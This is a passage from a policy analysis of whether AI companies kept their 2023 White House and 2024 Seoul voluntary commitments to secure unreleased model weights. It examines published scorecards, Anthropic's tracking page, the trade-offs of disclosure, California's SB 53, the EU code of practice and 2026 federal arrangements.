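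Meta still considers open release an option under the new framework. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised to release those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). The most important safety decision for such models is whether to release their weights.

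METR found measures for weight security in all twelve frameworks except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company. Naver did address misuse and loss of control, and promised to deploy systems only with effective safeguards. It may cover security in other policies, so the omission does not necessarily mean that it considered the promise inapplicable. Paragraph III also introduces its examples with "such as", so a company could argue that it was free to reduce risks by other means. That argument works only if stolen weights would do no severe harm, because a safeguard on Naver's own service would not apply to a stolen copy.

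## Whether companies reported on what they did

The White House commitments require no public report on weight security. OpenAI and Anthropic still described some of their controls in detail, but most signatories published nothing that outsiders could use to check their weight security. The Seoul signatories did promise some reporting, with wide exceptions, but METR's December 2025 comparison included safety frameworks from only twelve of the twenty signatories.

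### What the White House signatories agreed to report

The White House text of September 2023 describes the commitments as promoting "safe, secure, and transparent" development of AI. Only the sixth commitment requires public reports, and these cover models rather than company security. The companies agreed to publish each model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. They also agreed to report the safety tests they had run, the model's effects on problems such as bias, and the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. A company could publish all of this without mentioning where it kept the weights or who could copy them.

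The second commitment is to share information with governments and other companies, including about attempts to get around safeguards. Stealing weights might count as such an attempt, but the phrase more naturally describes users tricking a model into answering forbidden questions. Even a confidential report to the government about weight security was therefore implied at best.

Signatories could stay silent about weight security without breaking their commitments. But without some report, outsiders can't tell whether a company built a good insider threat program or did nothing after signing.

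### What the Seoul signatories agreed to report

In paragraph VII of the Seoul text, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI. Paragraph III includes security controls for unreleased weights, so a company should explain which controls it has introduced as well as those it might use.

There are two exceptions, one for information that would increase risk and one for sensitive commercial information. It is unclear whether the phrase "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" qualifies both exceptions or only the commercial one. If it qualifies only the commercial one, a company may withhold anything that would increase risk even slightly. Almost any detail about security helps an attacker slightly, so this reading would exempt nearly everything about how a company protects its weights. It makes more sense to apply the phrase to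 both exceptions, which would require the company to weigh the risk against the public benefit.

Companies should still give fuller information to trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A signatory that keeps its alarm settings secret from the public still has a reason to share them with a trusted party, but it decides what is appropriate.

It is less clear whether the companies promised to report on their safeguards against insiders, because the opening list of best practices that mentions insiders is outside paragraphs I to VI. But the companies also agree, at the start of the document, to keep the voluntary commitments that follow and to publish a safety framework showing "how they have achieved this". The list comes after that sentence, so a framework should arguably show how a company followed those practices too.

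The wording also supports the opposite view. The companies "also affirm" the best practices, which suggests that these are additional to the commitments the framework has to demonstrate. The framework must focus on severe risks, while the list of practices includes matters such as labelling AI-generated content. Most plausibly, a company has to report on how it guards against insiders when a theft by one of them could cause severe harm, because controls that ignored insiders would hardly be "robust" under paragraph III. That condition would nearly always be met for a dangerous model. Few companies seem to have read the text this way, since only three of the security passages that METR quoted mentioned insiders or employees as a threat.

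### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

All twelve companies in METR's December 2025 comparison had signed the Seoul commitments. The other eight signatories, which had no framework in the comparison, were 01.ai, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They include all three Chinese signatories. By this count, about 60% of signatories had kept the main Seoul promise ten months after the Paris deadline, though some of the eight may have published relevant policies in another form.

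Eleven of the twelve frameworks, covering 55% of all signatories, addressed weight security. Paragraph VII promises transparency about implementation, but a framework mostly describes what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous, so the 55% figure overstates how much the companies reported. A reader of Magic's framework, for example, couldn't tell whether the company had yet seen the evidence of danger that would trigger its protections. Amazon's account of its existing controls was closer to a report, though no outsider had confirmed it.

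### A scorecard for the White House signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough public check on the 2023 promises. Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three colleagues at Harvard and Stanford turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all sixteen signatories. They accepted only information that a company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Each company could therefore raise its own score by publishing evidence.

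The researchers collected each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts by hand, then used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them scored every question separately and disagreed on roughly one in four answers, which all four researchers then settled.

Three of the 30 questions dealt with weight security. To earn the point for a secure environment, a company had to describe controls around the weights themselves, and good general cloud security was not enough. The point for insider threats required a detection program connected to the company's models or AI services. The point for limited access required evidence that only authorised staff who needed the weights for their role could access them. Restricting access to data or code did not count. In the White House text, companies also promised to treat weights as core intellectual property, but no question covered this.

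| Company | Secure environment | Insider detection | Limited access | Reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | It described two-party controls and an insider risk program, but did not specifically say that it restricted access to weights |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | It described controls for models and logged access requests, but no insider program for its AI |
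| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | It described a secure research environment and a service for approving access, with nothing found on insider detection |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | It described weight security on its cloud, but not insider detection or staff access for its own models |
| Google | No | No | Yes | It limited access by business need, but gave no details on weights or insiders for Gemini |
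| Meta | No | No | No | It stated intentions without evidence that it had acted on them |
| Inflection | No | No | No | It restricted access to data and code, not specifically to weights |
| Cohere | No | No | No | It cited a general security standard and limits on cloud access |
| IBM, Nvidia | No | No | No | They offered related services to clients, but did not clearly disclose using them for their own models |
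| Salesforce | No | No | No | It offered insider detection to customers, with no clear sign of using it for its own AI |
| Apple | No | No | No | It described a secure cloud system that did not address weights |
| Adobe, Scale AI, Stability | No | No | No | The researchers found no relevant evidence |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | The researchers did not consider it a frontier developer |

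Excluding Palantir, four companies showed evidence of a secure environment, three of limited access, and one of insider detection. Anthropic received its single point for insider detection because a policy indicated that it had a program, which is little evidence of how well the program worked.

The seven original signatories of July 2023 earned eight of a possible 21 points with evidence, or 38%, and the nine companies that signed later earned none. Wang and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap across all the commitments, and suspected that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. That seems especially likely for weight security, because companies such as OpenAI and Google had more valuable weights to protect than Adobe or Salesforce.

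Companies scored much higher on the commitment to report publicly on their models, averaging 64%, than on weight security, which had the lowest average of all eight commitments. The comparison is imperfect because describing a model's abilities is easier and less risky than describing its defences, but it still suggests that an explicit duty to report leads companies to disclose more.

### Two averages for the same promise

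The study gives two averages for weight security, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir. Sixteen companies with three points each could earn 48 points in total. Amazon and Google earned one each, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each:

(1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 48 = 8 / 48 = 16.7%

The detailed tables also give Palantir all three points by default:

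(8 + 3) / 48 = 11 / 48 = 22.9%

Wang and colleagues still gave both figures in the final version, published in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. In the results section, they report an average of 22.9% and state that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which can't all be true. If Palantir gets its default points, the average is 22.9%, but ten companies have zero and one has full marks. If it doesn't, eleven have zero and the average is 16.7%.

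Palantir's overall result is also inconsistent. The text of the arXiv version and the final paper both give 36.7%, or 11 points out of 30, but the detailed table gives 47%, or 14 out of 30. The difference is the three points for weight security. The researchers may have changed Palantir's score without updating every passage.

Leaving Palantir out gives 8 / 45, or 17.8%, which is close to the figure in the abstract and probably the fairest summary. The other two averages count Palantir as either a failure or a success for not publishing security measures for a frontier model it didn't have.

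The average across all eight commitments also varies between versions. It is 52% on the conference's abstract page, 53% in the arXiv abstract and 54% in the abstract of the final paper. The results section gives 53.3%, which matches the detailed table's total of 256 points, including Palantir's default points for weight security. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion about the companies.

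### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company left its weights unprotected. They acknowledged that companies might keep their promises without publishing anything, and that security concerns could be a reason not to publish.

Some zeros are also debatable readings of the public evidence. Google and Microsoft got no point for insider detection, although Google DeepMind and Microsoft had both described such work in 2023. Neither company tied these measures to the flagship model the researchers examined, so the zeros depend partly on how specific the evidence had to be.

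The researchers don't seem to have applied that requirement equally to every company. Google earned its point for limited access with a document about how it protects its production services in general. Cohere wrote that only employees who needed its cloud infrastructure for their jobs could access it, and got zero because cloud infrastructure is not the same as weights. Anthropic got credit for security measures it "is implementing", but Meta got none for measures it intended to have in place. Anthropic had given more detail than Meta, which may justify the difference, but a stricter scorer could have given neither company credit.

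If these cases were corrected by giving Google and Microsoft one point each for insider detection, the total without Palantir would rise from eight points to ten out of 45, or 22%. Most signatories would still have published nothing that met any of the three criteria.

The choice of flagship models is a bigger problem. Six of the ten companies with no points had already published the weights of the model that the researchers examined: Cohere, IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability. IBM, for example, understandably said little about keeping its Granite model secret, since anyone could download it. Security still mattered if these companies had stronger models in development, as some may have. But their zeros are weaker evidence of a broken promise than a zero for a company that keeps its best weights private.

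None of the questions covered which attackers a company was defending against. A company could earn all three points with an insider program that caught only careless employees and an environment that kept out only amateurs. The scores therefore don't show whether the protection would stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence agency, which is the question RAND's categories raise. The scores also wouldn't fall if a company quietly stopped preparing for state attackers, as long as its other published descriptions stayed the same.

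### Two other reviews

Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her July 2024 article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, she found progress on testing models, watermarking and safety research. She found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

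Asking companies can reveal measures they have never published, but it also lets them choose what to emphasise. The researchers found the same problem in companies' published statements. Eight of the sixteen signatories had published material on how they were meeting the commitments, and three of the eight (Inflection, Meta and Salesforce) scored zero on weight security. One statement claimed, without offering proof, that the company was "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards" for unreleased models and taking part in industry events. The researchers thought such statements could weaken the commitments, because each company judged its own performance.

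In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and colleagues published an earlier review, *Do companies' AI Safety Policies meet government best practice?* It scored the policies that several companies had described for the Bletchley summit against recommendations from the British government. Those policies covered weight security, so the review was relevant to the White House promise, but the recommendations were different from that promise and more detailed. A company could score well by describing good plans, which were probably all that anyone could expect to compare three months after the White House announcement.

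Ó hÉigeartaigh's group examined what companies planned, Heikkilä reported what they said when asked, and Wang's group assessed what they had disclosed publicly. None of the three inspected a company's systems or saw its access logs.

### Anthropic's tracking page

Anthropic went further than most signatories by publishing a page on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, counted 72 promises on the page when it appeared in November 2024. Anthropic's policy chief described the aim as "Walk the walk when you talk the talk" and hoped the page might lead to shared standards. Wang and colleagues praised it as an example for other companies because it linked commitments to actions, but said this did not show whether Anthropic met their criteria.

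The security part of the page has changed since then. The table compares an archived copy dated 19 November 2024 with the version of 23 July 2026.

| | Archived copy, dated November 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" | "Cybersecurity Safeguards" |
| Attackers considered | "significant threat actors, including nation-states" | "sophisticated threat actors" |
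| Access to models | Two-party controls, checks on each user and multifactor authentication | The same |
| Suppliers | Unspecified inspection and control measures | Documented security programs, independent audits and recognised certifications for vendors that handle Anthropic's data or infrastructure |
| Related commitments | G7 code of conduct | G7 code of conduct and Trusted Tech Alliance |

The archived copy is dated November 2024 but includes later edits, because it mentions Anthropic's Economic Index, a research project launched in February 2025. The older wording on attackers was therefore still in use in February 2025 or later. By 28 August 2025, Anthropic had replaced it with "sophisticated threat actors".

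The new heading drops the words "insider threat", which name half of what the White House companies promised, but the six items under the old heading did not describe an insider threat program. They covered general security controls, outside assessments, threat modelling, misuse of models, suppliers and features for business customers. Two-party control, the measure most relevant to insiders, appeared under a separate heading and remains there.

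Replacing "nation-states" removed information, because the old phrase showed that Anthropic considered state attackers when it planned its security. The new phrase probably includes them, since few attackers are more sophisticated, but it could also describe a skilled criminal group. Even under the old wording, Anthropic committed only to taking account of states' methods, not to stopping them.

The wording on attackers changed at around the same time that Anthropic decided, in May 2025, to exclude sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, but no public explanation links the two. Companies often edit web pages for routine reasons, and the tracking page didn't reliably reflect the policy. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders again, but the page's heading still didn't mention them in July 2026.

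It has also become less focused on protecting Anthropic's own systems. Four of the six items under the old heading covered this, compared with four of eight in the July 2026 version. The new list begins with a program that lets security professionals apply for restricted uses of Anthropic's models and a product that scans customers' code. These may be useful for cybersecurity in general, but they don't help anyone judge whether a thief could copy the weights.

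### Reports that Anthropic dropped the White House commitments

In March 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

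The archived copy of the tracking page lists those commitments as the fourth of eight sets. The copy includes material from February 2025 or later, so the commitments were on the page for at least part of that year. Anthropic could still have deleted them in early March if the copy was made just before the deletion or after Anthropic restored the entry. According to the brief press account, Clark did not dispute the deletion but did dispute the inference that Anthropic had abandoned the promises.

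A more basic weakness of the archived page was that it didn't show which of Anthropic's work related to the 2023 White House commitments. Each description of the work named related commitments, but the White House ones appeared only in the list at the end of the page. The security section named only the G7 code. In July 2026 the descriptions still didn't mention the White House commitments. Even if the closing list still includes them, a reader can't tell from it what Anthropic did about a particular promise.

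Reporting through other channels did not necessarily add much. The G7 governments' code of conduct also covers insider threats, and companies can report on it through a framework run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. But Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answered the first question, on how the company classifies risks, by referring readers to the tracking page, which is the company's own account and not independent confirmation.

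### The dispute over secrecy

The best argument for saying little is that describing security controls helps attackers. For example, a thief who knows that copying 100 gigabytes in a day sets off an alarm can copy 90 instead. Knowing which twelve engineers can read the weights would tell the thief whom to try to bribe.

Wang and colleagues accepted this danger but replied that at least one company had met each of the three criteria, so other companies could probably disclose more without revealing anything sensitive. OpenAI had publicly described its system for approving access, and Anthropic had explained two-party control in 2023. No public evidence suggests that either disclosure led to a theft.

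The absence of known harm is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that disclosure was harmless, because successful thefts may stay secret, especially if a state is behind them. A large company might also be able to reveal controls that would be risky for a smaller one to discuss, because it has more layers of defence behind them.

The criteria required so little detail that meeting them was unlikely to help an attacker. A company could have earned the point on insider threats by confirming that it had a program covering its models, which a competent spy would already assume. Security designers also generally try not to rely on an attacker's ignorance, because staff leave, documents leak and outsiders learn how systems work by probing them.

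Secrecy is especially weak protection against insiders. An engineer who handles weights every day knows how to request access, who approves it and probably which shortcuts colleagues take, so not telling the public about two-party approval doesn't hide it from that engineer. Announcing that the company monitors access might even deter some thefts, if the monitoring is real.

The dispute becomes easier to resolve when it is about particular pieces of information. The following table suggests one way of dividing them.

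| Information | What it would show | Help to a thief | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an insider program covers weights, and who is responsible for it | That someone has to keep the promise | Almost none | Public |
| Roughly how many people can copy weights | Whether access is narrow | Slight | Public |
| Whether staff caught attempted thefts in a test | Whether the controls work | Depends on the detail | Summary for the public, full results for an auditor |
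| Who can copy weights and why | Whether each person needs access | Considerable, since it identifies targets | Auditor |
| Alarm settings and unfixed weaknesses | How a theft might succeed | Very great | Auditor, and a government if necessary |

Reporting the first two rows would do companies little harm. For example, a company could report that it had cut the number of employees who can copy its best model from 400 to 60. This would not prove that all 60 needed access, but it would be much more informative than a promise to limit access to the right people. The company might find the figure of 400 embarrassing, but that is a different objection from saying that publishing it would help a thief.

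Companies can also be too cautious in good faith. A security team gets the blame if a published detail contributes to a theft, but little credit if the public understands the company's defences better, so the person approving a statement is usually safest removing anything specific. That is a good reason to agree on a standard list of disclosures in advance, as Wang and colleagues recommended when they proposed a report six months after a company makes a commitment. The report would explain what the company had changed because of its promise, which would separate new protection from measures it would have taken anyway.

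### Confidential reports and outside audits

A company could avoid much of this dispute by reporting to a government in private. Officials could see diagrams, test results and a list of people with access, and compare them with intelligence about recent attacks. The Seoul text encourages this but lets each company decide what is appropriate.

Private reporting would help the public only if someone disclosed that it had happened. Otherwise, the public couldn't tell a company that had reported to its government in detail from one that had sent nothing. A short public statement giving the date, the agency and the subjects covered would solve this at almost no risk. Companies may need the government's permission even for that, since Wang and colleagues noted that companies can't always disclose on their own what they have shared with officials.

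There is little evidence that the White House signatories used such a channel to report on weight security. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned the researchers' point for sharing information with the government, and they earned it for agreements that let the U.S. AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Testing a model through an interface shows what it can do, but not how well the company protects its weights.

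Outside audits can be done by someone other than a government, which is an advantage for companies whose customers or staff distrust the authorities in their home country. On its July 2026 page, Anthropic says that independent assessors examine how effective its cybersecurity is, and that it provides the resulting documents on a separate website for customers and others interested in its compliance. Its policy also requires regular reports on the risks of its models, reviewed by independent outsiders.

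The value of an audit depends on what the auditor examined. Cohere cited SOC 2, a widely used standard for auditing how service companies protect data, but the researchers gave the company no credit because it had said nothing specific about model weights. A company could protect customer records very well and a research cluster poorly. A useful public summary would therefore confirm that the audit covered the systems used to train and run the models, and would identify the attackers the auditor considered, which the researchers' scorecard does not include.

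Tests can be more persuasive than a review of documents, but small numbers of them are easy to overrate. Suppose an auditor asks a trusted employee to try to remove a dummy file ten times, and the company stops every attempt. If each attempt really had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Ten failed attempts to take the file would be good evidence that the system doesn't lose it half the time, but poor evidence that the system could withstand a patient operation by an intelligence agency. The agency might need only one success and would probably try methods that the employee in the test didn't know.

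## Whether the promises still apply

Neither set of promises has an end date. In the July 2023 White House text, the companies say they intend to keep their promises until regulations "covering substantially the same issues come into force". By late 2026 both California and the European Union had binding rules on the security of model weights, so a signatory could argue that its White House promise had lapsed. The Seoul text has no expiry clause, so a new law doesn't end the promises made there.

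### The expiry clause

The words "come into force" in the clause clearly rule out bills, drafts and proposals, but "regulations" is less clear. American lawyers often use it for rules that an agency issues under a statute, but here it may also cover statutes themselves. The preface to the White House text refers to future "laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", and it would be odd if the promises stayed in effect after an act of Congress on the same subject just because no agency had yet issued a rule.

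The clause doesn't require the regulations to be federal, or even American. But the context suggests federal regulations, since the companies made their promises to the federal government, the preface mentions bipartisan legislation, and its only plan for other countries is a code of conduct. The case for counting state law is easier to make than the case for foreign law, because state law binds American companies at home. But a foreign law can also cover weights stored on American servers if it applies to every model sold in that country.

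"Substantially the same issues" could refer to the eight commitments together or to each one separately. If it refers to each one, a law on weight security would end the third commitment and leave the other seven in force. If it refers to all of them, the third commitment lasts until regulation covers most of the list, including labels for AI-generated content and research on bias. The eighth commitment, to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, may never have a legal equivalent. The wording supports treating the commitments as a set, because "these voluntary commitments" last until a single event, but their purpose supports treating them separately, because they were meant to fill a gap until legislation covered it.

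No one is responsible for deciding whether the condition has been met. The sentence begins "Companies intend", so each company can judge for itself, and it doesn't have to announce its conclusion. A signatory could privately decide that the third commitment had ended and stop following it while the public still thought it applied.

The Seoul signatories have less freedom on this point. In AGORA's copy of the text, their approaches to the three promised outcomes "may evolve in the future", but the signatories must explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. The outcomes, such as managing severe risks, stay in place. However, the text treats all eight numbered paragraphs as "approaches", including the one on security controls for weights, so a company could weaken those controls, publish its reasons and say it had followed the procedure. The promise to invest in safeguards against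 insiders is outside the numbered paragraphs, so the permission to change approaches doesn't cover it, though a promise to follow "current best practices" changes as the practices do.

### What changed in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. That ended some developers' legal duty to tell the government how they protected their model weights. Later that year the administration also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had controlled exports of certain model weights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected a replacement for the rule.

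Neither step withdrew the companies' promises. A president can revoke an earlier president's order, but the companies made the 2023 commitments, and the expiry clause depends on new regulation, not on who is in office. The Trump administration does not appear to have formally released the signatories. However, the administration that asked for the promises, and might have asked about them again, is no longer in office. The text is now in the archived copy of President Biden's White House website.

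The new administration's July 2025 plan, available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), encouraged developers to release open-weight models, but it also recommended that agencies help AI companies protect their work from hackers and insiders. That recommendation didn't mention the 2023 promises.

Anthropic has said more than any other signatory about whether it is still bound. A co-founder said in March 2025 that the company would honour its voluntary commitments, and in July 2026 Anthropic still described itself as "meeting and working towards" them. No signatory seems to have declared that either set of commitments has expired. Most have stopped mentioning the White House promises, which could mean that they consider those promises finished, absorbed into later policies, or no longer worth publicising after three years.

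### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its weight security requirements apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This requirement is much like the third White House commitment, including its coverage of insiders, but it also covers tampering. The law doesn't define "unreleased", but it separately defines deploying a model, which supports the view that the weights of a model already being sold are still unreleased if customers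 can't download them.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer has to describe its practices and then follow them, so a company can comply by describing modest controls. The law also doesn't require an insider detection program or access limited by job function. But unlike the White House text, it legally requires a company that writes those measures into its framework to carry them out.

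Companies may remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why. This is much clearer than the Seoul exception for sensitive information, because readers can at least see that something is missing.

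Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and secretly used it without injuring or killing anyone, this rule would not require a report. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

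In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how the company protects model weights and serves as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic describes its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and as sometimes going beyond the law. Its tracking page links both documents to the Seoul commitments, so the company evidently doesn't think a legal duty on the same subject has replaced its Seoul promise.

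### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can meet this duty. Developers that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

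The security chapter settles several matters that the White House text left open. A developer must protect a model throughout its life, including after commercial launch, until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The developer must also state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any others it expects. For a leading developer, those others should surely include foreign intelligence agencies, though the code doesn't name them.

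An appendix lists specific measures, such as encryption, a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and background checks on staff who could access them. Developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense because a thief has little reason to steal something worse than a free download. However, a model can lose protection when a different company publishes a better one. The security provisions of all three texts exclude GPT-4, but for different reasons. The White House promise excluded it by name. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below SB 53's threshold. That is above the EU's threshold, but much better models are now free to download, so the code's security measures would no longer cover GPT-4 either.

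| | White House, July 2023 | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights covered | Unreleased weights of models beyond the "current" frontier | Unreleased weights of models above 10²⁶ operations, if the developer is large | Unpublished weights of models with systemic risk, unless a better model is public |
| Attackers | Cyber and insider threats | "Internal or external parties" | Insiders, non-state outsiders and others the developer expects |
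| Level of security | Comparable with trade secrets, "appropriately secure" | Whatever the company's framework describes | Enough to stop the attackers it has named |
| Publication | None required on security | The framework, with explained redactions | A summary where needed to assess or reduce risk, with fuller documents for the EU's AI Office |
| Reporting a theft | None required | Only if someone dies or is injured | Within five days for a serious breach |
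| Breach | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Breaking the code doesn't automatically lead to a fine, since the European Commission would have to find that the company had broken the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

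### Whether these rules end the White House promise

A company that wanted to be released from its promises would have its best argument if the clause applies to each commitment separately. SB 53 and the EU rules both cover theft of unpublished weights by insiders and outsiders, and both are in force. Under the clause, regulations must cover the same "issues" but need not impose identical duties, so it wouldn't matter that California omits the detection program. An argument from EU law also has a minor technical advantage, because the AI Act is formally a "Regulation".

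The argument fails for companies that the laws don't cover. Several White House signatories, such as Stability, probably fall below California's revenue or computing thresholds, and it would make little sense for a law to release a company from its commitment without covering it. On this view, the third commitment would have lapsed for the largest developers and would still apply mainly to companies with less valuable weights.

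Reading the commitments as a set avoids that result and fits their wording better. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act comes close to covering all eight subjects, so the White House promises most likely still applied in late 2026. The choice of reading matters most for the two measures that SB 53 leaves out, limiting access by job function and detecting insider threats. Companies that have signed the EU code must take similar measures anyway, but Meta has not signed it.

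Federal law could change whether the promises still apply by overriding state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against those laws that directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones and raised the possibility of using federal funding as leverage, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and earlier attempts in Congress to override state rules had failed. At the end of September 2026 Duball described Congress as still at an impasse. SB 53 was still in effect at that point, and a class action against OpenAI over a hacking incident cited it.

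OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, want different things from Congress. As 高 reports, OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace state laws, and hopes that California, New York and Illinois will first pass similar laws that Congress can then adopt. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Bills were available by the summer, including a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates that draft to the same week as OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a federal duty to secure weights, the case that the 2023 promise has expired would become much stronger. If it overrode state laws without replacing them, that promise would again be the main American commitment on securing weights.

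### The 2026 review of models before release

The federal government set up new arrangements with developers in 2026, but they are voluntary and deal mostly with what models can do. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute, access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. Insurance Journal reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the stated aims included advancing "the state of AI security", but that phrase is too general to show that the centre inspects how companies guard their model weights.

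On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order prohibits using this part to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

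The order uses the words "cybersecurity" and "insider-risk" in its conditions for the government's access to a model, but this does not mean it took over the 2023 promise. The conditions are evidently meant to stop a model from leaking during the review, and they set no standard for the developer's own servers during the months of training before that. The order also lists protecting intellectual property from theft by adversaries as a national policy, but it does not require developers to provide that protection.

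When the order appeared, even the review's safeguards for weights and trade secrets were unsettled, and a legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the government would work them out during implementation. The review could itself create a new target for thieves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems might attract malicious actors. The size of the risk depends on whether officials query a model on the developer's servers or receive a copy, and the order refers only to "access", which could mean either.

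The government finished the framework in early August and showed it to the companies without publishing it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it, and that the public did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. 高 adds that the review left out open-weight models for the time being. On 9 September a coalition writing through Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release the document. It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is unclear whether it contains detailed rules on weight security or none at all.

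The secrecy also makes it hard to tell how voluntary the review is. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that it was in effect "soft compliance", because a company could hardly refuse once the White House saw a national security risk in its model. The commentary on Mondaq similarly expected that taking part might prove close to mandatory, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. If that is right, companies may be following binding security demands that nobody outside can read. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public can't judge the quality of the tests. Outsiders also can't tell whether an unpublished document covers "substantially the same issues", as the expiry clause requires. In any case, a formally voluntary framework is unlikely to count as "regulations".

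The joint commitment that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September is public, and none of its four layers mentions the theft of weights or dishonest employees. The layers are internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the first layer, which covers the "capabilities and alignment" of models and requires companies to make sure their models don't hack other systems. An auditor might look at weight theft and dishonest employees, but the companies didn't promise that.

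The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so it can't trigger the expiry clause either. It says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. An intelligence chief would be well placed to ask companies about spies, but whether the group will do so is a guess.

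### A broken promise under consumer law

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company makes it publicly and then misleads people about it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC looks for a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do.

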